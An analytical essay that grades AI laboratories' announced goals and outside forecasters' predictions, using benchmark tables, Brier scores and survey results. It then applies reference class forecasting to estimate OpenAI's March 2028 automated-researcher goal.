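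The test was less independent than it appeared. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and had access to the solutions for all but a planned set of 50. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know this. Fortune (2025) called the episode "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". Access to the solutions doesn't prove that OpenAI trained o3 on them, but it means the December score lacked the kind of outside check DARPA arranged for GALE.

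Both of o3's scores also came from a flawed test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, which together made up 42% of the total. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of the main set and 88% of the hardest problems on the corrected version. The corrections may have made some problems easier to get right, but they can't account for most of that rise. The 25% score overstated what o3's users would get, but someone who took it as a sign of coming progress in AI mathematics would have done better than someone who ignored it.

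### Unannounced successes and abandoned projects

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, he found it with Claude. Anthropic doesn't seem to have set a public deadline for such a proof, so the result doesn't count toward the company's on-time rate, despite its importance to AI.

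The nearest thing to a deadline came from someone else, Aidan McLau, who in 2024 gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. The seven problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, each carry a $1 million prize. Taylor grades the forecast false. A different company's model produced the proof less than 11 months after McLau's deadline.

OpenAI had been far more cautious about 2026. It expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" that year and more significant ones in 2028 or later. OpenAI was writing about AI in general, so Anthropic's proof counts and the first expectation is met. The grade "met" understates the result, because the proof was one of the more significant discoveries and came at least a year early.

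Failures can be just as hard to find. The public learned that OpenAI had disbanded its robotics team when a co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, mentioned it on a podcast in 2021. The company had announced the household robot under its founders' names, but laboratories have little reason to publicize an abandoned goal as prominently. OpenAI's measure of intelligence, the first goal on the 2016 list, also seems to have lapsed without a prominent announcement.

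Selective reporting can distort a laboratory's record in either direction. Suppose a laboratory works towards 20 results and achieves 10. Its chief executive publicly promised 4 of the most ambitious, and the laboratory achieved only 1 of those. Someone who tracks the promises would calculate a success rate of 25%, while someone who reads the press releases would see 10 successes and no failures. The true rate is 50%, but neither reader could work that out without the laboratory's internal list of goals.

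A forecaster can't correct for this by counting famous surprises, such as the Riemann proof, as met goals. The count would also have to include every failed attempt at a great problem, and almost nobody outside the laboratories knows how many there were. Surprises are better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of how often laboratories meet their announced goals.

### Test results, products and effects on work

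The table sorts the main statements by kind of goal, with grades as of 5 December 2026.

| Kind | Goal | Type of statement | Due | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | OpenAI: robot does basic housework | Commitment | No date | Unmet |
| Technical | OpenAI: agent follows complex instructions | Commitment | No date | Met |
| Technical | OpenAI: one agent solves many games | Commitment | No date | Not gradable |
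| Technical | OpenAI: beat top Dota 2 professionals | Commitment | August 2018 | Met late |
| Technical | Amodei: AI can pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Expectation | 2026 | Met |
| Technical | Musk: AI smarter than any single human | Expectation | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Technical | OpenAI: AI can make very small discoveries | Expectation | End of 2026 | Met |
| Technical | Anthropic: "powerful AI" | Expectation | Early 2027 | Not yet due |
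| Deployment | Altman: release GPT-4.5 in weeks and GPT-5 in months | Commitment | 2025 | Met |
| Deployment | Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | Expectation | September 2025 | Missed; probably met late at Anthropic |
| Deployment | Amodei: AI writes essentially all code | Remark | March 2026 | Not gradable |
| Benefit | Altman: agents change companies' output | Remark | End of 2025 | Not gradable |
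| Benefit | OpenAI: AI interns speed up its researchers | Commitment | September 2026 | Not gradable |

These goals are too few and too famous to give a reliable success rate. The laboratories reached several of the technical goals, sometimes late or by a method they had not planned, but the one that needed a physical robot has still not been met after ten years.

Product releases have been the most punctual, but OpenAI announced them at short notice, as Tesla did with its Dallas launch. In February 2025 Altman announced on X that GPT-4.5 would come out within weeks and GPT-5 within months. GPT-4.5 came out 15 days later and GPT-5 just under six months later. In the same post he said OpenAI would no longer release o3 as a separate model, but it did release o3 separately in April. A punctual release doesn't show whether customers will find the product useful.

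No laboratory in the table set a numerical goal for its effect on work, the area where impressions are least reliable. Patel reminded Amodei of a study in which experienced programmers thought AI was making them more productive, when they were about 20% less productive. The study is from 2025 and today's models are much better, so the loss is out of date, but the study is still a reason to distrust a laboratory's reports that its staff feel they work faster. Amodei replied that the gains at Anthropic were "really unambiguous" and pointed to how quickly the company releases models. That speed also depends on how many chips and people the company has.

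In an interview three years earlier, Amodei had predicted systems that would be hard to tell apart from a well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel agrees that such systems now exist, but he had assumed they would also automate large parts of office work, and they have not. He therefore asked Amodei when an AI would be as good as a video editor who had spent six months learning his tastes, since he could judge that job for himself. Amodei guessed one to three years, or between February 2027 and February 2029. Patel can check the prediction by whether he still prefers to hire people.

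## How well outside forecasters predicted AI progress

Forecasters with no product to sell offer an alternative to developers' dates. They include AI researchers answering surveys and superforecasters, people who have predicted world events unusually well in earlier contests. Most of their forecasts underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, whereas Tesla and Waymo usually gave dates for their cars that were too early.

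### The Brier score

One result can't show whether a forecast of 70% was a good one, so scorers average over many forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose someone makes two forecasts:

- 80% for an event that happens: (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04
- 30% for an event that doesn't happen: (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09

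The average Brier score is 0.065. The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and someone who picks probabilities at random averages 0.33. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If an event happens, a forecast of 2% scores 0.96, while a forecast of 40% scores only 0.36.

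Brier scores are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance to each of a hundred far-fetched events will probably score very well without knowing much about any of them.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had put on four AI results that occurred:

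| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students, and AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. If we treat the four results as yes-or-no questions, the experts' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Both groups would have done much better by answering 50% every time. But four questions is a very small sample, and the errors aren't independent, because anyone who underestimated language models would have got all four wrong.

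The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so general pessimism about technology can't explain why they underestimated AI progress. Experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram that year and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

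Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events or things that change slowly.

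### Surveys of researchers in 2016 and 2022

In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked 352 machine learning researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a good school essay and winning at poker. For each milestone, they gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI reaching it. In February 2023 Rethink Priorities gave the median answers a Brier score of 0.21. Its grader judged that AI had met 10 of the milestones, and the survey respondents had expected about 9.

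The grader also tested how more and less optimistic forecasts would have scored. The score would have been 0.26 if every predicted timeline had been 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if every timeline had been shortened by the same factor. The researchers therefore seem to have got the overall pace about right.

The researchers were much worse at predicting which milestones would come first. Giving each of the 32 milestones a 28% chance, which also adds up to about 9, would have scored 0.22. AI progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics. The scoring is slightly unfair to them because it rounds their probabilities down. For example, a milestone given a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within seven counts as 10% at five and a half years.

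Several of the grades are also open to dispute. Grace had asked when a task would be "feasible", meaning a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. Outsiders can't easily tell what a laboratory could do but hasn't done. After readers objected, the grader changed "beat the best StarCraft players" from met to unmet, because an AI had beaten professionals but not clearly the best ones. He also changed "explain its moves in a computer game" from unmet to met, because ChatGPT could do it.

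These changes raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21. The whole increase came from the second change, because the researchers had given the explanations only a 10% chance. They had given StarCraft 50%, which scores 0.25 whether or not the milestone is met. Readers also argued about school essays and translation at the level of a bilingual amateur, both of which the grader had counted as unmet. If he had counted both as met, the score would have been 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% throughout.

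In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander counts the essay milestone as met in 2023, the year the researchers had predicted. By his grading, their predictions were too early for six milestones and too late for six. He writes that he would have been in awe of the researchers if Grace hadn't repeated the survey in 2022.

In the repeat survey, nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. The researchers expected AI to win at poker in 2027, but it had already done so in 2019. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey, met five milestones that the researchers had expected to be four to ten years away.

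Alexander suspects that many respondents had no real model of AI progress, and that "five to ten years" is what people say about any task that sounds fairly hard. That answer turned out well in 2016 and badly in 2022. The forecasts partly support him. In the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had always said the same number of years away, and not at all if they had kept a fixed date in mind. The wording of the question also mattered a great deal. In 2016 the median date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but for every occupation it was 2138.

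A later survey also underestimated AI progress. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a great unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years before the median date.

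### AI 2027 and its pace of progress

Some outside forecasters expected much faster progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has AI taking over coding and then AI research during 2027. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares actual progress with the scenario's pace. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion in April 2025, and the scenario has the leading company worth $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that value in October, taking about six months instead of two, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

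A February 2026 assessment put progress on its quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the assessment averaged within each category first to keep one subject from dominating. A plain average of all 15 would have given 75%, and the median would have been 84%.

One of the scenario's worst misses was on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The best score was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue exceeded the forecast, at a rate of about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

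By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, and it used 75% as a working figure. Some of that rise came from dropping old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had gone badly. The project's largest error was about how prominent AI would become in public opinion. It also conceded that, as far as it knew, China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, as it does in the scenario by mid-2026.

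Progress ran at 75% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, so a change predicted to take 12 months would take 16, or 1.33 times as long. This was a smaller error than that of driverless-car developers, whose eventually met goals took between 1.6 and nearly 4 times as long as promised.

The authors' expectations changed much more than their grades did. They pushed their dates back during 2025. Then, within three months, one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

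### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. Most came through its newsletter and its posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Benchmark | Best score, end of 2024 | Median forecast | Result |
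|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |

Two of the forecasts were almost exact, one was 7 points too high, and the Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the result stood at 66%, but the result was later corrected, which makes the forecast about 13 points too low.

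The respondents' explanations suggest two reasons for the Cybench error. Some thought about how hard the test was instead of extending the trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, which might bring scrutiny. This second group was partly forecasting what companies would disclose, so they could have been wrong even if they judged the technology correctly.

Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so these estimates have an average Brier score of 0.26.

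The biggest surprise was revenue. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning at a combined rate of $16 billion a year, but the actual rate was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion, but even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

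### Forecasts for 2026

The largest current source of such forecasts is a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since mid-2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts from industry, universities and elsewhere. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Luck can greatly change a score on so few problems, and counting only the best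 score from any model favors lucky results.

The panel again underestimated the pace of progress in spring 2026. The evaluator METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long those tasks take humans. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR credited an Anthropic model with 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

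These measurements are rough. METR's estimate of 12 hours for another model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a range of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026). But forecasters with good records were also changing their minds. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, made predictions about software engineering on 14 January 2026 and a month later called them "much too conservative" (*Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

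If AGI arrives before 2100, the panel's median date for it is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The same people expected slower progress on benchmarks than occurred, but the 2022 tournament gives little support for moving their AGI dates earlier on that basis. Accuracy on its short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks.

Todd's review of AI forecasts, the broadest recent one, covers the 18 months to October 2026. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. His rule is that what company heads predicted would happen in six months took between six and 18. Amodei's forecast about AI writing 90% of code fits that rule if Anthropic met it by February 2026, but Musk's forecasts about driverless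 cars fall far outside it.

Todd includes his own errors. In August 2025 he expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026, although Epoch AI corrected faulty problems in June, which probably accounts for some of the rise. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July.

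In November METR reported on how much AI speeds up AI research, which matters more to *AI 2027* than any benchmark. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. That would mean AI alone was speeding up progress roughly 1.8-fold, and *AI 2027* has that figure reaching 1.9-fold by the end of 2026.

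In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), Zvi puts this several months ahead of the scenario. He adds that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up. He may be right, but METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times is compatible with being well behind schedule or well ahead of it. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders can't narrow the range.

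### Whether the question or the forecaster explains the errors

Outside forecasters and developers have mostly answered different questions, so comparing their records doesn't establish that outsiders are too cautious and developers too bold. Developers seldom announce a benchmark score in advance, and few surveys include questions about when a particular company will launch a particular product. The best test is therefore to see how the same people do on different questions.

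Open Philanthropy compared forecasts with outcomes using a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, which offered cash prizes for accuracy. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. The kind of question clearly matters, because general caution would have made their forecasts too low on everything.

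Future benchmark scores are easy to underestimate because scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve. Suppose a model solves 2% of a test's problems, and the odds of solving a problem double every three months. After three months the score is about 4%. A forecaster who expects another 2 points every quarter will predict 10% after a year and 18% after two, but the actual scores will be 25% and 84%. Todd says he made roughly this mistake in early 2025. A benchmark forecast comes true if any laboratory reaches the score, whereas only Tesla could meet its goal for Austin.

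Accuracy also depended on who made the forecast. The AI Digest's respondents were almost exactly right about FrontierMath for the end of 2025. Most of the expert panel, asked some months later about the same benchmark, expected a score below 32% a full year after that. The AI Digest's respondents were enthusiasts who followed AI closely, which seems to have helped, but those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

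Outside forecasters sometimes expected deployment to be slower than it was. They badly underestimated revenue, and the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the figure was 5.7%. Chatbots and coding agents can reach millions of customers over the internet as soon as they are good enough, whereas robotaxis have to be built and approved city by city. Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. The State of AI Report got 33 of its 69 predictions right, but that total covers all these subjects, so it doesn't show which ones the report predicts reliably.

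A goal also differs from a median forecast. Events should come later than a good forecaster's median date about half the time. A company may set dates it has only a 30% chance of meeting, to push its staff, and it will then miss about 70% of them even if it judged the odds correctly. OpenAI's warning that it might totally fail to build its research intern suggests a goal of this type. An outsider who reads every announced date as the developer's median forecast will overestimate how overconfident developers are, though investors who relied on those dates may not accept that as an excuse.

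Even a perfect benchmark forecast can mislead someone who wants to know how useful AI will be. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At OpenAI, the models could handle tasks of about 16 minutes with 80% success, after he adjusted for unclear instructions and faulty tools. At Google, the figure was 9 minutes. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

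Some of that gap comes from how people measure a task's length. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the problem, and an expert in that area might be up to ten times as fast. Even if we allow for the full factor of ten, the benchmark estimates are still three to four times too long. The rest of the gap may arise because real work comes with vague instructions and no test for the right answer. A forecaster who underestimated benchmark progress in 2025 may therefore have been about right about what AI could do unaided in an office, or may even have overestimated it.

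## How to turn the record into a probability

Outside forecasters were too cautious about benchmark scores, and carmakers were too optimistic about their own cars, so a reader weighing a new goal can't simply adopt either group's date. Another way to reach a probability is reference class forecasting, which means counting how often developers met comparable goals, then adjusting for how the new goal differs.

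### The steps of reference class forecasting

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large construction projects, turned Kahneman and Tversky's outside view into a routine for government budgets. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes three steps and the conditions for a final adjustment:

1. Choose a class of past projects that is large enough for statistics but similar enough to the new project.
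2. Collect the outcomes of those projects and work out how common each outcome was.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.
4. Adjust the result only if there is evidence that the new project differs from the class.

Flyvbjerg examined the cost overruns of 172 finished road projects for the UK's Department for Transport. The overrun was at most 32% in 80% of them. A planner who expects a motorway to cost £100 million should therefore budget £132 million if they accept a 20% risk of overspending, or £115 million if they accept a 50% risk. They can justify a smaller budget only with evidence that they estimate costs much better than the planners of past roads did.

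The engineering firm Arup used these figures in 2004 to check the budget for a tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters had added 25% to a base cost of £255 million, for a total of about £320 million. Judging by past rail projects, they needed to add 57%, for a total of £400 million, to have an 80% chance of staying within budget. Arup found no sign of the advanced risk analysis that might have justified a smaller addition. The city later opened a shorter line, made from parts of this route and another, for £776 million. Because the line changed, this is an imperfect test of Arup's figure, but it doesn't suggest that the figure was too high.

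Flyvbjerg's claim that the method bypasses human bias is too strong, because a person still has to choose the reference class and make the final adjustment. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes choosing the class as both art and science. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) calls judgements like the final adjustment subjective because they are untested at the planning stage.

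Flyvbjerg acknowledges that the method is also weaker for new technologies, because they have few precedents. He recommends adding between 10% and 200% to the cost estimate for an IT project, but gives no distribution to show which part of that range is most likely. For a software system estimated at £10 million, that means adding anywhere from £1 million to £20 million.

### How the choice of class changes the answer

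For an announced AI goal, the outcome is usually whether the developer met it, so the distribution shrinks to a success rate. The areas covered so far offer very different ones:

- **Company surveys:** infrastructure leaders told Gartner that 28% of their AI use cases fully met expectations.
- **Graded programmes:** BBN's translation team met DARPA's third-phase targets in five of eight categories, or 63%.
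- **Clinical trials:** the main outcome favoured AI in 70 of 86 published randomised trials, or 81%.
- **Driving:** none of the 18 executives' predictions on Brooks's list that were due by the end of 2025 came true.

Suppose a company promises that by 2028 its robots will carry medicines around a hospital without human help. The buyer is an organisation installing AI, which suggests a 28% chance of success. The contract may contain numerical targets, which suggests 63%. The product is for healthcare, which suggests 81%. It is also a machine that has to move safely among people, which suggests 0%.

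The driving predictions are the best match because the robots, like the cars, are most likely to fail in unusual situations that the developer didn't foresee. The trials are a poor match, even though they took place in hospitals, because weak products seldom reach a trial. A forecaster should therefore choose a class by the most likely cause of failure, before looking up the rate. If two classes are about equally defensible, giving both rates is more honest than picking one.

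### Estimates from small samples

A record of 0 out of 18 doesn't mean the next promise has no chance at all. A simple correction starts from a uniform prior, which means that before looking at any cases the forecaster treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* cases, the expected rate is

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The table's 95% intervals use the same prior.

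| Goals | Met | Simple rate | Expected rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives' driverless-car predictions | 0 of 18 | 0% | 5% | 0–18% |
| Tesla's robotaxi goals, on time | 1 of 7 | 14% | 22% | 3–53% |
| BBN's third-phase translation targets | 5 of 8 | 63% | 60% | 30–86% |
| Published trials of medical AI | 70 of 86 | 81% | 81% | 72–88% |

The correction matters most for small samples with extreme results and hardly changes the rate for the trials. Gartner's 28% can't go in the table because Gartner published the number of leaders it questioned but not the number of use cases they described.

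The starting assumption also matters more when there are few cases. Some statisticians add half a success and half a failure instead of one of each, which would lower the executives' expected rate from 5% to 2.6% but leave the trials' rate at 81%.

These intervals are too narrow if the cases aren't independent. The 18 executives' misses probably share a cause, so they may contain no more information than three independent ones. Three failures in three cases give an expected success rate of 1/5, or 20%, four times the 5% in the table. BBN's eight results are related too, since one team produced them all using the same underlying technology.

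### Correcting for failures that stay private

Even a large sample can mislead if developers publicise their successes more often than their failures. Suppose 30 of 100 projects succeed, and 90% of the successes but only 40% of the failures become public. Outsiders then see 27 successes and 28 failures, a success rate of 49% instead of the true 30%.

A forecaster can reverse this calculation by dividing each visible count by the share that became public. The 27 successes represent 27 ÷ 0.9 = 30 projects and the 28 failures represent 28 ÷ 0.4 = 70, which gives the true success rate of 30%. Only the ratio of the two shares affects the answer. If successes are twice as likely as failures to become public, the forecaster can halve the visible successes, leave the failures unchanged and recalculate the rate.

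The two shares are hard to find because doing so requires a full list of projects. Antidepressants are one of the few areas with such a list, since companies must register trials with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if they want to use them to get a drug approved. De Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, traced 105 of these trials. The FDA considered 53 of them (50%) positive. Companies published 52 of those 53 but only 25 of the other 52, so the published record should have shown a success rate of 52 out of 77, or 68%.

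Ten of the published negative trials appeared positive because their authors had left out unfavourable outcomes or promoted a secondary outcome to the main one. This raised the share of published trials that appeared positive to 62 out of 77, or 81%. A forecaster who corrected only for unpublished trials would get 67%, still well above the true 50%.

Relying on memory can add to the problem. Other researchers cited the positive trials about three times as often as the negative ones, so someone who estimates a success rate from well-known examples will probably be further off than someone who counts every paper.

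*From case-control averages to validated subgroups* gives a second case, 238 psychiatric trials funded by the Stanley Medical Research Institute. Of these, 36% were positive. Researchers published 86% of the positive trials and 53% of the negative ones, so about 48% of the published trials were positive.

In these two sets, positive trials were 2.0 and 1.6 times as likely to be published as negative ones. If the same ratios held for medical AI, where 81% of published trials succeeded, the success rate across all trials would be between 68% and 73%. This estimate is rough because nobody has shown that AI trials go unpublished at the same rate as psychiatric ones. The gap may also have changed over time. All 25 of the antidepressant trials completed in 2004 or later were published, including nine negative ones. The gap is probably much larger for companies' internal projects. If their successes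 were ten times as likely to become public as their failures, a visible success rate of 81% would mean a true rate of 30%.

No such correction is needed when someone lists the goals before the results are known and then follows up on every one. Brooks did this, although he didn't choose his list at random.

### Late goals and open goals

A success rate also depends on when the forecaster checks. Suppose developers met 3 of 10 goals on time, 2 a year late and 1 two years late, and the other 4 are still open. The on-time rate is 30%, and the rate two years after the deadline is 60%.

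The 60% is right if all four open goals are at least two years overdue. If two of them are only one year overdue, the developers could still meet them in the coming year, so counting them as failures makes the two-year rate too low. Dropping them gives 6 out of 8, or 75%, which is too high because it removes only goals that were already late.

Survival analysis solves this problem. Medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of a study. The most common version, the Kaplan–Meier method, works through one period at a time and counts only the cases with data for that period:

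- At the deadline, 7 of the 10 goals are unmet.
- During the first year, developers meet 2 of those 7, which leaves 5/7 unmet.
- During the second year, there are data for only 3 of the remaining 5 goals. Developers meet 1 of them, which leaves 2/3 unmet.

The chance that a goal is still unmet after two years is 7/10 × 5/7 × 2/3, or one in three, so the chance of meeting it within two years is 67%. This calculation includes the two recent goals only for the time they have been observed.

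This works only if the recent goals have about the same prospects as the older ones. Goals that developers have given up, as General Motors did with Cruise, should stay in the count as unmet. If developers had abandoned the two goals after a year, the two-year rate would be 60% after all. Survival analysis also can't predict what happens beyond the longest period in the data. Developers might meet the remaining third of the goals three years late, or never.

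### What would count as an automated AI researcher

OpenAI's next major goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is a good test of these steps because it is still open and its wording has already changed. Altman first called the system a "true automated AI researcher", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025). The Decoder reported that it would be fully autonomous and could run independent research projects. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took the goal to mean original research from start to finish.

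By June 2026 OpenAI's goal sounded easier to meet. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that by March 2028 "we may have a significant fraction of our research" done by AI systems working with OpenAI's researchers. A system that did a third of the work under close direction could meet that description, and the word "may" means it isn't a commitment. In September OpenAI again spoke of creating an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but described one that works under human supervision.

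None of these statements has a threshold, so the goal as announced is not gradable. A forecaster has to supply a test, and the probability will apply to that test and not to OpenAI's wording. One that is close to the original announcement would be:

*By 31 March 2028, an OpenAI system completes at least 10 of 20 research projects with no human help after the initial brief. Each project would take a skilled researcher about a month, or 160 working hours. Researchers from outside the company choose the projects and judge the results.*

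The one-month project length is an assumption, since OpenAI hasn't said how long a project its system should be able to handle. Small differences in wording can greatly affect whether a goal counts as met. In October 2026, after OpenAI had declared its own goal met, the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) gave only a 43% chance that OpenAI's intern announcement met a stricter milestone, which required an "autonomous" system.

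Whether OpenAI will declare success in 2028 is a different question, and a yes is more likely. The closest precedent is the intern goal, which the company declared met on time. One success in one case gives an expected rate of 2/3, but the interval runs from 16% to 99%, so this precedent is almost no help in estimating the probability.

### An illustrative estimate for March 2028

Two classes seem about equally defensible. One is the dated goals and expectations of AI laboratories and their leaders, which involve the same technology as the goal. Six of those in the earlier table can be graded and have either come due or been met. Three came true on time: AI that can pass for an educated person in conversation, very small discoveries, and the release of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The three that didn't were the Dota 2 win, Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human, and Amodei's forecast about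 code.

The other class consists of four driverless-car goals that, like OpenAI's goal, required the developer to do something it had never done: Brin's from 2012, Waymo's public service from 2018, Tesla's million robotaxis from 2019, and Tesla's empty cars in Austin from 2025. Developers met none on time but met two within two years of the deadline. The percentages below include the small-sample correction.

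| Class | Met on time | Met within two years of the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Six laboratory goals | 3 of 6: 50% | 4 of 6: 63% |
| Four driverless-car goals | 0 of 4: 17% | 2 of 4: 50% |

This gives a probability of 17% to 50% for March 2028 and 50% to 63% for March 2030. The real uncertainty is much greater, because the interval for the laboratories' on-time rate alone runs from 18% to 82% and the four driving goals come from only two projects. The 63% may be slightly low, because two of the laboratory goals are less than two years overdue. All ten goals were public before the results were known, so there is no need to correct for unpublished failures, although people may have forgotten other goals that developers missed.

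The next step is to adjust the rate for this particular goal. The laboratory rate is probably too high, because the three successes met easier goals than this one. OpenAI announced its two models at most six months ahead, and "very small discoveries" is an easy standard to meet. Without the model releases, the laboratories' record is 2 of 5, and the expected on-time rate falls from 50% to 43%.

The best direct evidence is how well OpenAI's agents do research tasks without help. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. By interpolation, the task length at which agents succeed 35% of the time grew from a little under two hours to about six, doubling roughly every four months.

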